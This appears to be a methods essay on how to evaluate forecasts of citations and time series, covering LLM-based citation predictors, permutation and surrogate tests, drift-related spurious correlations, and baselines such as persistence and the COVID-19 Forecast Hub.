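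PreScience's test papers averaged 5.77 citations in their first 12 months, so forecasting zero for every paper would be wrong by 5.77 on average. The best method, the AI agent, was wrong by 4.31 on average, a skill score of 0.25 relative to forecasting zero. Forecasting the median for every paper would do at least as well as forecasting zero, so the agent's skill over the best constant forecast is at most 0.25. The agent still ranked the papers usefully, and its forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the outcomes.

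One small Qwen model in LLM4Impact's monthly results serves as an accidental baseline. Its AUC was 0.500, so it was no better than chance at telling papers that would be cited from those that would not, yet its error was only 0.360 on a logarithmic scale. A larger Qwen model had a higher AUC, 0.648, but a much larger error, 1.245. About nine in ten papers have no citations in their first few months, so a method that forecasts nearly zero for every paper gets a low error. Cao and colleagues recognise this problem and also report ranking measures. Their own model had an AUC of 0.802 and an error of 0.286.

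For yearly forecasts, LLM4Impact reduced the average error by 10 percent compared with the best earlier model, and by 7 percent on papers from years after its training data. But a simple rule, such as predicting the average for papers from the same field and year, might account for much of the accuracy of all these models. When Cao and colleagues removed the component that adjusts forecasts for field and date, the error rose by about 10 percent.

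MIRAI's rank correlation with five-year citations was 0.62 for papers from early 2021. Li and Jacobson chose not to adjust for field and relied on the model to infer it from the text. If typical citation counts differ between fields, mixing fields can raise the correlation, much as mixing career ages did for the h-index. On two-year citations, MIRAI had a rank correlation of 0.58, against 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.31 for Hermes 3, but these language models are weak baselines because neither was trained on the task.

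PreScience does include simple extrapolation in a different task, forecasting how the share of papers on each topic will change. For pairs of topics, extending the past trend in a straight line had the highest R² of the five methods, 0.19. For single topics its R² was 0.15, slightly below the 0.17 of a method based on authors' h-indices.

### Longer horizons and larger errors

LLM4Impact's errors grow with the horizon. On papers from the same years as its training data, the error on a logarithmic scale was as follows:

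| Years after publication | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4Impact | 0.577 | 0.670 | 0.725 | 0.763 | 0.793 |
| Best earlier model | 0.623 | 0.738 | 0.806 | 0.857 | 0.895 |

An error of 0.577 means that a typical forecast is off by a factor of about 1.8, and an error of 0.793 means a factor of about 2.2. Cao and colleagues also report a rank correlation that stays near 0.8 from the first year to the fifth. This correlation is between scores based on citation counts and scores on an index that adjusts for topic, so it does not measure the accuracy of the forecasts.

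MIRAI's correlations rise with the forecast horizon. Li and Jacobson attribute this to short-term counts being noisier. Adding up citations over more years is enough to produce such a pattern, even if a model predicts later years no better than the first. Suppose papers' average yearly citations have a variance of 1, and luck adds an independent variance of 1 each year. A model that estimated every paper's true average exactly would have a correlation of 0.71 with the one-year total and 0.91 with the five-year total, although its typical error would more than double, from 1 to 2.2 citations. Its correlation with the fifth year's citations alone would be 0.71, the same as for the first year.

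A better test of long-range forecasting would therefore score each year's new citations separately. Cao and colleagues' dataset includes these yearly counts as well as the cumulative ones, so other researchers could run this test.

### Venue, authors and wording

Cao and colleagues also checked which inputs drive the forecasts, using 20 computer science papers. They changed the authors, publication year, venue or highly cited references one at a time. Changing the venue had the largest effect in all the models they tested, while changing the authors had a much smaller one.

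The table shows how much altering the abstracts changed the forecast of five-year citations, on average, for two versions of LLM4Impact that use language models of different sizes.

| Change to the abstract | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences in random order | +15.7 | −1.3 |
| First sentence only | −118.6 | −48.3 |
| Generic text | −105.6 | −58.5 |
| Another paper's abstract | −94.3 | −35.4 |

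The forecasts clearly depend on what the abstract is about and hardly at all on the order of its sentences, at least in the larger version. Cao and colleagues conclude that the language model uses the abstract's content. That seems right, but the test cannot separate the effect of a good idea from that of a fashionable topic, since replacing the abstract removes both. Twenty papers from one field are also weak evidence about the other fields in the data.

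The language model may also have picked up hints of the outcome from its training text. Cao and colleagues limited the citation network to what was known when each paper came out, but the test papers date from 2005 to 2020, and the Qwen models were trained later, on text that may discuss the papers that became famous. Cao and colleagues argue that the models cannot recall citation counts, because the models forecast badly when asked directly. Training on 800,000 papers could still teach a model to make indirect use of what it knows about a paper's later fame. Li and Jacobson's comparison guards against this for GPT-4o and Hermes 3, whose training data ended before the test papers appeared.

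A prominent venue may bring a paper more readers, so the strong effect of venue is not a fault in itself. But it suggests a baseline that needs no language model, the average citations of earlier papers from the same venue. This baseline would work only for the 46 percent of papers in the dataset with a recorded venue.

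## Which shuffle tests which hypothesis

A shuffle removes some information from a dataset and keeps the rest, and the conclusions it supports depend on what it removes. The paper shuffle, for example, kept each scientist's output but removed any lasting differences between scientists in the quality of their papers. Physicists and neuroscientists have worked out in some detail which shuffles suit data that change slowly over time, and researchers have applied several kinds of shuffle to citation records.

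### The permutation test

A permutation test compares a statistic from the real data with the values it takes after many shuffles:

1. Choose a statistic that should be large if the suspected pattern exists, such as the correlation between two variables, and calculate it for the real data.
2. Reorder the data at random, in a way that would make no difference if the pattern did not exist, and calculate the statistic again.
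3. Repeat step 2 many times and count the shuffles whose statistic is at least as extreme as the real one.
4. Calculate the p-value:

p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as extreme) ÷ (1 + number of shuffles)

If 30 of 1,000 shuffles do at least as well as the real data, p is 31/1,001, or 0.031.

Under the null hypothesis, reordering makes no difference, so the real order's statistic is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,001 values. The extra ones in the formula count the real order. Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that leaving out the ones can produce p-values of exactly zero. If a geneticist runs 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes with no effect, no shuffle will match the real statistic for about 30 of them, and their p-values will be 0 ÷ 1,000. Corrections for multiple testing cannot remove these false discoveries,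 because zero multiplied by any number is still zero. Even in a single test with 20 shuffles and a 5 percent threshold, leaving out the ones raises the false-positive rate to 2/21, or 9.5 percent.

The formula is exact if the shuffles all differ from one another and from the original order, according to *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014). Most programs allow repeats, so the formula slightly overstates p-values. Phipson and Smyth calculate that it overstates a p-value of 0.05 by about 2 percent when the statistic has 1,000 possible values.

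A shuffle test can give a very low p-value even when the effect is weak. Catt (2026), in *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information*, tested whether a measure of how strongly a series depends on its own past can identify the series that models will forecast well. Across 47,992 monthly series, every p-value was 0.001, the lowest possible with 1,000 shuffles. But for two of the three forecasting methods, the measure's correlation with accuracy was only 0.11 to 0.13, so it explained 1 to 2 percent of the variance in ranks. For the third, the correlation was negative. Catt warns that with this many series, a permutation test can rule out only an association of exactly zero.

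### Exchangeability

Step 2 is valid only if the data are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The heights of ten people picked at random are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a well-shuffled pack are also exchangeable, although they are not independent, since an ace on the first card makes an ace on the second less likely. Daily temperatures are not exchangeable, because a year in which freezing and sweltering days alternate is far less likely than a year with the same temperatures in their usual order.

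The values of a running total are not exchangeable either. Suppose a scientist's h-index over seven years is 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 10 and 12. A persistence forecast has a total squared error of 15. When the seven values are shuffled, the error averages about 127. Only two of the 5,040 possible orders, the real one and its reverse, have an error as low as 15, so p is 2/5,040, or about 0.0004.

Any seven values that rise every year would give the same p-value, even if the sizes of the rises came from coin tosses. The test rejects only the hypothesis that the values were equally likely to come in any order, which is implausible for a running total anyway, so it provides no evidence of skill at forecasting growth.

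To look for a pattern in growth, the researcher can shuffle the six rises (1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2) and add them up again. The persistence forecast has an error of 15 in every order, so its p-value is 1. But a test for alternation gives a p-value of 0.1, because the real rises alternate perfectly and only 2 of their 20 possible orders do. If the h-index is a random walk with drift, its increments are exchangeable, so shuffling them is a valid way to look for departures from a random walk. Unlike the random-increment null, this shuffle keeps each scientist's own rises, which preserves the differences between people.

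### Rhythms in attention

Many psychologists have shuffled single time points to test whether attention switches rhythmically between objects. In a typical experiment, people watch two objects for a faint target that appears at varying delays after a flash. The researchers calculate how often people detect the target at each delay and split this curve into waves of different frequencies. They interpret a strong wave, often at 3 to 8 cycles per second, as a rhythm in attention. To judge whether the wave is significant, they shuffle the time points of the raw data many times and count how often a shuffled curve has an equally strong wave.

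This shuffle removes every kind of structure in time, so the test cannot distinguish a rhythm from a slow drift. In simulated experiments where people detected the target at random, the test's false positive rate was about 5 percent, as intended. The rate was far higher when accuracy followed a random walk with no rhythm. It was also too high when accuracy followed an irregular curve that had no autocorrelation but was the same in every trial.

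A better null model keeps the drift in the data. The researcher fits a first-order autoregressive model, in which each value is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus random noise, and uses it to generate artificial curves. These have the same correlation between neighbouring values as the real curve, but no rhythm. A re-analysis applied this method, and another from climate science, to public data from four published studies. The original tests had found significant rhythms in 11 of 23 curves, but the two new methods found none.

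The 11 original results are no longer good evidence that attention has a rhythm, since drift could have produced them. Attention may still have a rhythm that the new methods missed. In simulations, they detected few rhythms slower than 4 cycles per second, and few that changed accuracy by less than 20 percentage points from peak to trough.

### Shuffles that keep the autocorrelation

Researchers can also preserve autocorrelation without fitting a model.

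A *block shuffle* cuts the series into blocks and reorders them. It keeps the autocorrelation within each block but breaks it at the joins, so the blocks should be much longer than the time over which the series is autocorrelated. However, longer blocks leave fewer possible orders. Four blocks have only 24, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/24, or about 0.042.

A *circular shift* cuts the series once and swaps the two parts. This creates only one artificial join, but that join can be unrealistic. Cutting the seven-year career above after its fourth year gives 9, 10, 12, 3, 4, 6 and 7, where the h-index falls from 12 to 3 in one year. A real h-index can't fall, so a real career will differ from its shifted versions for this uninteresting reason. Applying block shuffles or circular shifts to the increments avoids this problem.

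A *linear shift* compares two series without wrapping either around. The researcher correlates the middle part of one series with the simultaneous part of the other, then with earlier and later parts. If the two series are related, the simultaneous parts should match best. This shift creates no artificial joins, but it leaves some data unused. It also assumes that one of the series is *stationary*, meaning that its statistical behaviour does not change over time. A running total that is still growing is not stationary.

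*Phase randomisation* is more elaborate. *Testing for nonlinearity in time series* (Theiler, Eubank and colleagues, 1992) describes it as part of a hierarchy of null hypotheses and calls the artificial series *surrogates*.

| How to make the surrogate | What it keeps | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle single time points | The values | Independent draws from one distribution |
| Simulate a first-order autoregressive model | Mean, variance, correlation between neighbouring values | Each value depends only on the previous one, plus noise |
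| Randomise phases | Mean, variance, the whole autocorrelation | Any linear process with normally distributed noise |
| Randomise phases, then restore the original values | The values and, approximately, the autocorrelation | The same process, seen through a distorted scale |

To randomise phases, the researcher uses a Fourier transform to write the series as a sum of waves, gives each wave a random starting point without changing its size, and adds the waves up again. The sizes of the waves determine the autocorrelation, so the surrogate keeps the original's autocorrelation but loses any other structure.

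Theiler and colleagues used forecasting error as one of their test statistics. They fitted a model to the first half of a series, forecast the second half one step at a time, and did the same for each surrogate. If forecasts of the real series are no more accurate than forecasts of the surrogates, autocorrelation may account for all of the model's accuracy on the real series.

Surrogates can also expose a misleading statistic. Theiler and colleagues simulated a chaotic system and estimated its dimension, roughly the number of variables needed to describe it. When they sampled the system very often, the estimate settled at a low number, which a researcher might take as proof of simple underlying rules. But surrogates without such rules gave similar estimates, because the low number came from autocorrelation between samples taken too close together. With samples 30 times further apart, the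 estimates for the original series differed sharply from those for the surrogates.

The Fourier transform treats a series as a loop, so a gap between the last and first values acts as a sudden jump. Theiler and colleagues recommend trimming the series until its ends roughly match. Trimming can't achieve this for a total that rises every year, so phase randomisation, too, should use the increments.

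### Ten methods on drifting signals

Harris's *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience* compared ten ways to test whether two drifting signals are related. Each simulation had ten artificial neurons whose firing rates drifted slowly over 200 trials, and an unrelated behavioural variable. In one version, the variable switched between 0 and 1 every 50 to 70 trials, as it might if an experimenter changed which of two choices was more likely to earn a reward. In the other, it drifted like the neurons. Harris tried to predict the variable from the neurons 1,000 times for each version.

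| Method | False positives, switching variable | False positives, drifting variable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary significance test | 100% | 100% |
| New random behavioural histories | about 5% | about 5% |
| Swapping whole sessions | about 5% | about 5% |
| Linear shift (stricter version) | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Testing on randomly chosen trials | 100% | 100% |
| Testing on blocks of consecutive trials | 54% | 92% |
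| Testing only on later trials | 1% | 61% |

Circular shifts and phase randomisation gave many more false positives than the linear shift. Harris attributes this to the loop problem, which makes the altered series worse predictors than the real one. Removing the autocorrelation with a first-order autoregressive model before the test was also unreliable, because the drifts did not follow such a model closely.

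The last three rows of the table use a looser criterion than the others. They count how often the neurons gave better predictions than the average of the trials used for fitting, whether or not the difference was significant. A rate of 61 percent is therefore less alarming than it would be for a test with a 5 percent threshold. The average is also a poor forecast of a drifting variable, which may since have moved far from it. Still, these results suggest that testing a forecast on later data is not enough to rule out a spurious relation.

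Of the two methods that met the 5 percent target, Harris prefers the first, which generates new random histories. It works when the experimenter has produced one of the series at random, for example with a computer program that chooses when the reward switches. The researcher runs the program many more times to get new sequences and checks whether the neurons predict the real sequence better than the new ones. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a neuron that a drifting electrode loses after 100 trials, just as the first block of an experiment ends. An ordinary test would find a strong relation between the neuron and the block, but many of the random sequences would match the neuron's disappearance about as well.

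The new sequences must follow the rules of the experiment. Harris and Miller (2023), in *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series*, give the example of a light that comes on only after a person has stopped pressing a button for a random time. Because the timing of the light depends partly on the person, drawing completely new times could produce a history that was impossible given the button presses. Harris and Miller instead redraw each waiting time within the range that would have led to the same presses earning rewards. They ran 1,000 simulations for each type of person. Their test wrongly found that the person could see the light in 48 simulations of random pressers and 45 of people with a clever guessing strategy. When the simulated person could see the light, the test detected this in 997 simulations.

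Meijer (2021), in *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price*, tried several of these methods on real recordings of 40,010 neurons in 58 mice. The firing rates of 70.5 percent of the neurons correlated significantly with the price of Bitcoin at the time, although the mice had no exposure to it. After correction for the number of tests, 34.7 percent still correlated significantly. A series of random numbers correlated significantly with only 4.9 percent of the neurons.

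| Method | Significant neurons |
|---|---|
| Ordinary test (Bitcoin) | 70.5% |
| Shuffling the time points of the price | 41.5% |
| Comparing with prices from 1,000 other periods | 5.6% |
| Linear shift | 4.2% |

Shuffling time points may have helped even less than the table suggests. A shuffled price is much like a series of random numbers, so this test should have about the same threshold as the ordinary one. Meijer seems to have counted only positive correlations as extreme in the shuffled comparison, which alone would remove nearly half of the significant neurons. When Meijer filtered out the slow trends in the price, the percentage of significant neurons dropped sharply, as expected if drift caused the correlations.

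### Swapping whole histories

Researchers cannot generate new histories for something they do not control, such as an animal's running speed or a scientist's career, but they can swap whole histories between units such as recording sessions, animals, countries or scientists. For example, they can pair the neural activity from one session with the behaviour from another and check whether the real pairs fit better than the swapped ones. Each history keeps its drift because only the pairing changes.

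This requires the units to be exchangeable, although the time points within them need not be. Harris warns that if an animal's performance and the recording quality both decline across sessions, the real pairs will fit better than swapped ones even if the neurons have nothing to do with the behaviour. Careers of different lengths present a similar problem. A researcher could swap careers within a cohort, but swapping a new assistant professor's career with that of a physicist near retirement would mostly test for a difference in age.

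With n units, the p-value also cannot be lower than 1/n!, because there are n! ways to pair n histories with n others. With three units, the lowest possible p-value is 1/6. Harris therefore recommends at least five sessions.

A newer method, the permute-match test, gets more information from a few units by examining each history separately. Suppose there are three animals, each with one recording of its speed and one of its position. The result is a *perfect match* if every speed recording correlates more strongly with the position recording from the same animal than with either of the other two.

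To bound the probability of a perfect match by chance, suppose speed and position are unrelated and the animals are independent draws from the same population. Let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the probabilities that a random speed recording fits best with the first, second and third position recordings. These sum to at most 1. The probability of a perfect match is q₁ × q₂ × q₃, which is largest when all three are 1/3, so it is at most 1/27. With n animals, it is at most 1/nⁿ.

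| Units | Lowest p-value, swapping | Lowest p-value, permute-match |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.037 |
| 4 | 0.042 | 0.0039 |
| 5 | 0.0083 | 0.00032 |

The researcher must decide in advance whether to match speeds to positions or positions to speeds, or else accept a perfect match in either direction and double the p-value. If there is no perfect match, the researcher uses the p-value from ordinary swapping. The test requires the units to be independent and identically distributed, which is a little stricter than exchangeability. With three ten-minute videos of zebrafish, the test detected a relation between how closely the fish aligned with one another and how fast they swam.

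### Reordering the papers in a career

In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues examined whether scientists do their best work at a particular stage of their careers. They studied 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years and measured each paper by its citations in the first ten years. Most of the physicists published their most cited paper in the first 20 years of their career.

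They then shuffled the citation counts among each physicist's own papers. This kept the publication dates and citation counts but broke the link between them. The most cited papers in the shuffled careers came at about the same times as in the real ones (p = 0.70). Under what Sinatra and colleagues call the *random-impact rule*, a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to be any paper in the sequence. If a physicist writes 30 of 40 papers in the first 20 years, the most cited one has a 75 percent chance of being among those 30. The early peak therefore reflects when physicists publish, and there is no sign that their early papers are better.

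This shuffle leaves every paper with its author, so it cannot test whether some scientists write better papers than others. Testing that requires moving papers between scientists, as the paper shuffle does.

Sinatra and colleagues also used shuffled careers to check whether the quality of a scientist's work is stable. They estimated Q, the personal factor in the Q-model, separately from the first and second halves of 823 careers with at least 50 papers. For 95.1 percent of the scientists, the two estimates differed by no more than shuffling the order of the papers would produce. Early papers can therefore help to forecast the average impact of later ones, but not when the best one will come.

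A null hypothesis that survives one test may still fail another. The random-impact rule concerns the position of a single paper, and Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that other measures might detect patterns that theirs did not. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) examines the timing of a person's top works relative to one another. These works tend to come close together in the careers of artists, film directors and scientists, but not in shuffled versions of those careers. Streak lengths also differ between real and shuffled careers.

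Both results can be true. Suppose a scientist writes 20 papers, and a streak of five consecutive papers includes the two best. If the streak is equally likely to occur anywhere, the best paper is also equally likely to fall anywhere, except that it is less likely to be near the beginning or end. But the two best papers will be next to each other 40 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent in a shuffled career. A streak of a few years could also leave the averages for the two halves of a long career fairly similar.

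In another null from the hot-streak study, the researchers picked a random work as the start of the streak and counted the works that followed. The number of works people produced during real streaks was consistent with this null (p > 0.05), so the test gives no evidence that people produce more during a streak.

If a scientist's papers came in completely random order, the earliest would predict the next one as well as the latest would. Streaks would make recent papers more informative, which may be one reason recent citations and recent pace have predicted better than career totals.

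### Rewiring citation networks

A researcher can also shuffle which papers cite which. The papers and their dates stay the same, but the references point to different papers.

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, used this method to study papers that go unnoticed for years and then suddenly become popular. They score each paper by drawing a straight line on its yearly citation chart from the year of publication to the peak year. For each year up to the peak, they divide the gap between the line and the actual citations by the actual citations (or by 1 if there were none). The sum of these values is the paper's *beauty coefficient*. A paper with no citations for five years and 10 in its sixth has a coefficient of 2 + 4 + 6 + 8, or 20. If citations rise in a straight line to the peak, the coefficient is 0.

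Ke and colleagues tested one null model that reassigned citations at random but still allowed papers to cite only earlier work. The highest beauty coefficient it produced was 30, compared with 1,722 for a real physics paper from 1951. A second null model, based on preferential attachment, also produced a much narrower range of coefficients than the real data.

Random citing and simple popularity therefore do not explain delayed recognition. Rejecting the first null is not very informative, though, because late success is almost impossible under that null. As the literature grows, each old paper competes with more new ones, so its yearly citations fall. Ke and colleagues left open whether the 2013 model of Wang, Song and Barabási, which would be a harder null to reject, could produce delayed recognition.

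A rewired network can also show that a score depends on something it should not. The *disruption index* is meant to measure whether a paper replaces the work it builds on. It uses three counts of later papers: those that cite the paper but none of its references (F), those that cite both (B), and those that cite only its references (R).

disruption index = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

An influential 2019 study found that small teams write more disruptive papers than large ones. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, argue that this mostly reflects the length of reference lists. Suppose 10 later papers cite only the original paper, 5 cite both it and its references, and 85 cite only its references. The disruption index is then (10 − 5)/100 = 0.05. If a longer reference list added another 100 papers that cite only the references, the index would fall to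 0.025, although nobody had used the original paper any differently. Larger teams cite more references, so their scores tend to be lower.

Huang and Xie tested how much of this decline is mechanical by building ten randomised networks that kept each paper's reference and citation counts almost exactly. In the real network, the average index falls by 0.0165 from papers with the shortest reference lists to those at the lowest point of the curve. In the randomised networks, where the index cannot reflect real disruption, it falls by 0.0141, about 85 percent as much.

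The result shows that papers with long reference lists would score lower even if disruption did not exist. It does not mean that 85 percent of the index is meaningless, and Huang and Xie do not claim that it does. Rewiring also destroys the tendency of later papers to cite a paper together with its references, so B is close to zero in the randomised networks, and their average index never becomes negative, whereas the real network's does.

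Huang and Xie then randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the reference lists were as short as those of single authors. This reversed the relation, so that larger teams had higher disruption scores. Huang and Xie also developed a new index that compares a paper with one of its references at a time and averages the results. The average score on this index rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new index is also much better than the old one at telling prize-winning and other celebrated papers from ordinary ones, with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.98 against 0.26 to 0.79.

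The new index may also have a mechanical problem, because it can depend on how often a paper is cited. Suppose a paper has 1,000 citations, one of its references has 100, and 50 later papers cite both. The paper's score against that reference is (950 − 50) ÷ (950 + 50 + 50), or 0.86. If the paper had only 10 citations, and 5 later papers cited both, the score would be zero. In both cases, half of the papers citing the less-cited work also cite the other. Celebrated papers and, on average, papers by large teams have many citations, so part of the new result could come from citation counts. Calculating the new index on the randomised networks, which keep those counts, would show how large that part is.

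### Matching the shuffle to the question

| Question | What to shuffle | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Do the values have any order in time? | Single time points | The set of values |
| Does one person's growth differ from a random walk with drift? | That person's yearly rises | The first and last totals, and the set of rises |
| Does a stationary series have structure beyond its autocorrelation? | The phases of its waves | Mean, variance and autocorrelation |
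| Does a series have structure that lasts longer than a few years? | Blocks of increments | The order within each block |
| Is a drifting series related to one that the experimenter generated at random? | Nothing; generate new random histories | The drifting series and the rules of the experiment |
| Are two drifting series related, given several units? | Whole histories, between units | Each history |
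| Are two series related, given one recording? | The alignment in time, by a linear shift (if one series is stationary) | The order within both series |
| Do scientists do their best work at a particular stage? | Citation counts, among each scientist's own papers | Publication dates and the set of counts |
| Do some scientists write better papers than others? | Papers from the same career year, between scientists | Each scientist's output |
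| Does a network score reflect more than the numbers of references and citations? | Which papers cite which | Each paper's numbers of references and citations |

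## Racing a model against rules that use no structure

Comparing a model with a baseline leaves the real data unchanged, unlike shuffling, but the result depends heavily on which baseline is used. The best evidence of this comes from epidemics, where dozens of teams have published forecasts of the same numbers before anyone knew the outcome.

### The usual rivals

| Rule | Forecast | Hard to beat for | Easy to beat for |
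|---|---|---|---|
| Last value (persistence) | The latest observation | Prices; slow-moving series a step or two ahead | Series with strong seasons or steady growth |
| Last value with past increments | The same, with a range based on the sizes of past changes | The same series, when the forecast must include a range | The same series as above |
| Seasonal repeat | The value one season earlier | Hourly or daily data with a strong cycle, many steps ahead | Almost anything one step ahead |
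| Historical average | The average of all past values | Stock returns; stable series far ahead | Running totals and other drifting series |

For a series that varies around a stable average, autocorrelation determines whether the last value or the average is the harder baseline to beat. Let σ² be the variance of the series and ρ the correlation between values one horizon apart. Forecasting the average gives a mean squared error of σ², and forecasting the last value gives 2(1 − ρ)σ², which is smaller only if ρ is above 0.5. Suppose that daily temperatures, after subtracting the seasonal average, have a correlation of 0.8 from one day to the next, and that each further day multiplies the correlation by 0.8. The last value's error is then 0.40σ² one day ahead, 0.98σ² three days ahead and 1.18σ² four days ahead, so the last value is the harder baseline up to three days ahead and the average is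 harder after that.

A blend of the average and the last value is harder to beat than either rule alone. Starting from the average and moving a fraction ρ of the way towards the last value gives an error of (1 − ρ²)σ². When ρ is 0.5, this is a quarter lower than the error of either rule, so a model that beats both by 20 percent is still less accurate than a blend with one adjustable number.

Forecasts of seasonal diseases need a different baseline, one drawn from past seasons. *Evaluating the roles of weather and bird dynamics*, a study of West Nile virus forecasts, notes that the historical distribution of cases has consistently been a competitive benchmark for this disease. Mosquitoes spread the virus mainly in summer, so cases in past Augusts are a better guide to this August than a week without cases in May.

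The usual no-change forecast can also repeat the wrong value. Many economic series are monthly averages of daily figures, and this forecast repeats the latest monthly average. *The New Benchmark for Forecasts of the Real Price of Crude Oil* (2020) shows that if the daily series is unpredictable, the best forecast is the last daily value, which can be up to 45 percent more accurate than the monthly average because the average is out of date by the end of the month. For a daily random walk with 20 trading days a month and daily changes with a variance of 1, repeating the monthly average gives a mean squared error of 13.35 for the next month's average, while repeating the last daily value gives 7.18, which is 46 percent lower. A model that uses daily data could therefore beat the usual benchmark by a wide margin without predicting any change in the price.

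### Scaling the errors

Averaging errors over many series requires a common scale, because an error of 50 deaths is large for Vermont and small for the whole United States. Percentage errors fail when the true value is zero. In 2006 the statisticians Rob Hyndman and Anne Koehler proposed the *mean absolute scaled error*, or MASE:

MASE = average absolute error of the forecasts ÷ average absolute one-step change in the training data

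The denominator is the one-step-ahead error of a persistence forecast on the data used to fit the model. For seasonal data, it is usually the error of the seasonal repeat.

The first six of the ten daily temperatures discussed earlier can serve as training data. They changed by 9, 4, 1, 5 and 8 degrees from one day to the next, an average of 5.4. The forecasts for the last four days were wrong by 1, 2, 4 and 1 degrees, an average of 2, so their MASE is 2 ÷ 5.4, or 0.37.

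A model with a MASE below 1 has not necessarily beaten persistence. Persistence itself has a MASE of 0.65 on those four days, because the temperature changed less than it had before, so a model with a MASE of 0.8 would have done worse. A simple rule can also have a MASE above 1. Hassanat and Altarawneh (2026), in *EASYRESEARCH*, tested forecasting software on monthly carbon dioxide levels at Mauna Loa. Over the last nine years, the seasonal repeat had a MASE of 1.283 and the best model, a neural network, had 0.368, which gives the network a skill score of 0.71 relative to the seasonal repeat. The score is that high partly because carbon dioxide rises every year, so the seasonal repeat is always about one year's rise too low. Adding the previous year's rise to the seasonal repeat would make a much stronger baseline.

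### Could the difference be luck?

The *Diebold–Mariano test* checks whether two forecasts of the same series differ in accuracy by more than chance would explain. For each date, the researcher subtracts one forecast's squared error from the other's. If the forecasts are equally accurate, these differences average zero in the long run. The test statistic is

DM = average difference ÷ √(V ÷ T)

where T is the number of forecasts. For one-step forecasts, V is just the variance of the differences. For longer horizons, it also includes twice their autocovariance at every lag shorter than the horizon.

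The extra terms matter because forecasts for longer horizons overlap. Four-week-ahead forecasts made one week apart share three weeks of the future, so an unexpected surge in those weeks will spoil both. Suppose the differences have correlations of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 at lags of one, two and three weeks. V is then 1 + 2 × 1.5 = 4 times the variance of the differences. A statistic of 2.4 that ignored the overlap would look significant, but the correct value is 1.2. Seventy-nine weekly forecasts would carry only about as much information as 20 independent ones. Overlapping returns caused the same problem for stock market forecasts.

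Short test periods need a further correction. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (Sitaula and Opitz, 2026) multiplies the statistic by √((T + 1 − 2Δt + Δt(Δt − 1)/T) ÷ T), where T is the number of forecasts and Δt is the horizon in steps. The correction shrinks the statistic by 18 percent with 20 forecasts four steps ahead, but makes almost no difference with 966 forecasts one step ahead.

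The Diebold–Mariano test compares two forecasts, while a forecasting competition may have dozens. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* reports no such tests because it is unclear how best to apply them across many models. Competitions also cover many places at once, and a new variant that makes a model's forecasts less accurate in Ohio will probably do the same in Indiana. Fifty states therefore provide much less evidence than fifty independent series would.

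### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub's baseline

From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from more than 90 research groups. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the combined forecast in its public communications. According to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, the hub created its baseline in May 2020.

Teams had to submit 23 quantiles for each forecast, such as the number of deaths that they gave a 95 percent chance of not exceeding. The baseline therefore had to produce a whole distribution. *Predict the future with the most recent value*, the manual page for a program that reproduces it, describes the method. For weekly deaths in one state, it works like this:

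1. Take the latest weekly figure as the central forecast for every future week.
2. List all past changes from one week to the next, and add the opposite of each change to the list. A past rise of 8 deaths thus also counts as a fall of 8.
3. Draw 100,000 changes from this list, interpolating between its values, and add each to the latest figure. Replace any negative results with zero. These are the possible outcomes for next week.
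4. Shuffle the draws and add them to next week's outcomes to get the outcomes for the week after. Repeat for later weeks.
5. Read off the 23 quantiles for each week.

Suppose a state reported 20, 24, 22, 30, 28 and 32 deaths in six successive weeks. The changes are +4, −2, +8, −2 and +4, and adding their opposites makes a list of ten. If we ignore the interpolation, next week's figure is equally likely to be any of 24, 28, 28, 30, 30, 34, 34, 36, 36 and 40. Two weeks ahead, the range widens to 16 to 48, with a 1 percent chance of each extreme. The central forecast is 32 for every week ahead.

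The hub's baseline adds up randomly drawn changes to forecast deaths, just as the random-increment null of Penner and colleagues added up randomly drawn rises to create artificial careers. But the hub draws from each state's own changes instead of one pool for everyone, and step 2 removes any drift, so the baseline forecasts no growth even in the middle of a surge.

The hub also chose a target that avoids most trivial predictability. Its source reported cumulative deaths, but the evaluation scored new deaths per week, so a team gained nothing from knowing how many people had already died.

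### Two-thirds of the models won

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer and colleagues, 2022) scored forecasts of weekly deaths over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. Its main measure was the weighted interval score, which is lower, and therefore better, when the forecast ranges are narrow and contain the outcome. If a forecaster gives a 50 percent chance that deaths will be between 40 and 60, and 30 people die, the score for that range is 20 for its width plus 40 for missing by 10, or 60 in total. The full score is a weighted average over many such ranges and the error of the median.

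Of the 27 models that submitted enough forecasts, 18 beat the baseline of repeating last week's deaths. The best was the hub's own ensemble, which combined all the submissions. It had 39 percent less error than the baseline and was the only model to beat it in every location. Of the nine that did not beat the baseline, eight had more structure than a random walk and did worse than it. The ninth was itself a random walk, with some handling of outliers, and scored almost the same as the baseline.

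The models' advantage grew with the horizon. Eleven had a lower average error than the baseline one week ahead, and nineteen did four weeks ahead. The last value becomes outdated as an epidemic rises or falls, which gives a model more room to improve on it.

Some of the baseline's worst errors came from bad data. When a state reported a backlog of old deaths in one week, the baseline repeated the spike in its forecast, and a model could beat it just by filtering out the reporting glitch. This probably explains only a small part of the models' success, since handling outliers barely improved the random walk.

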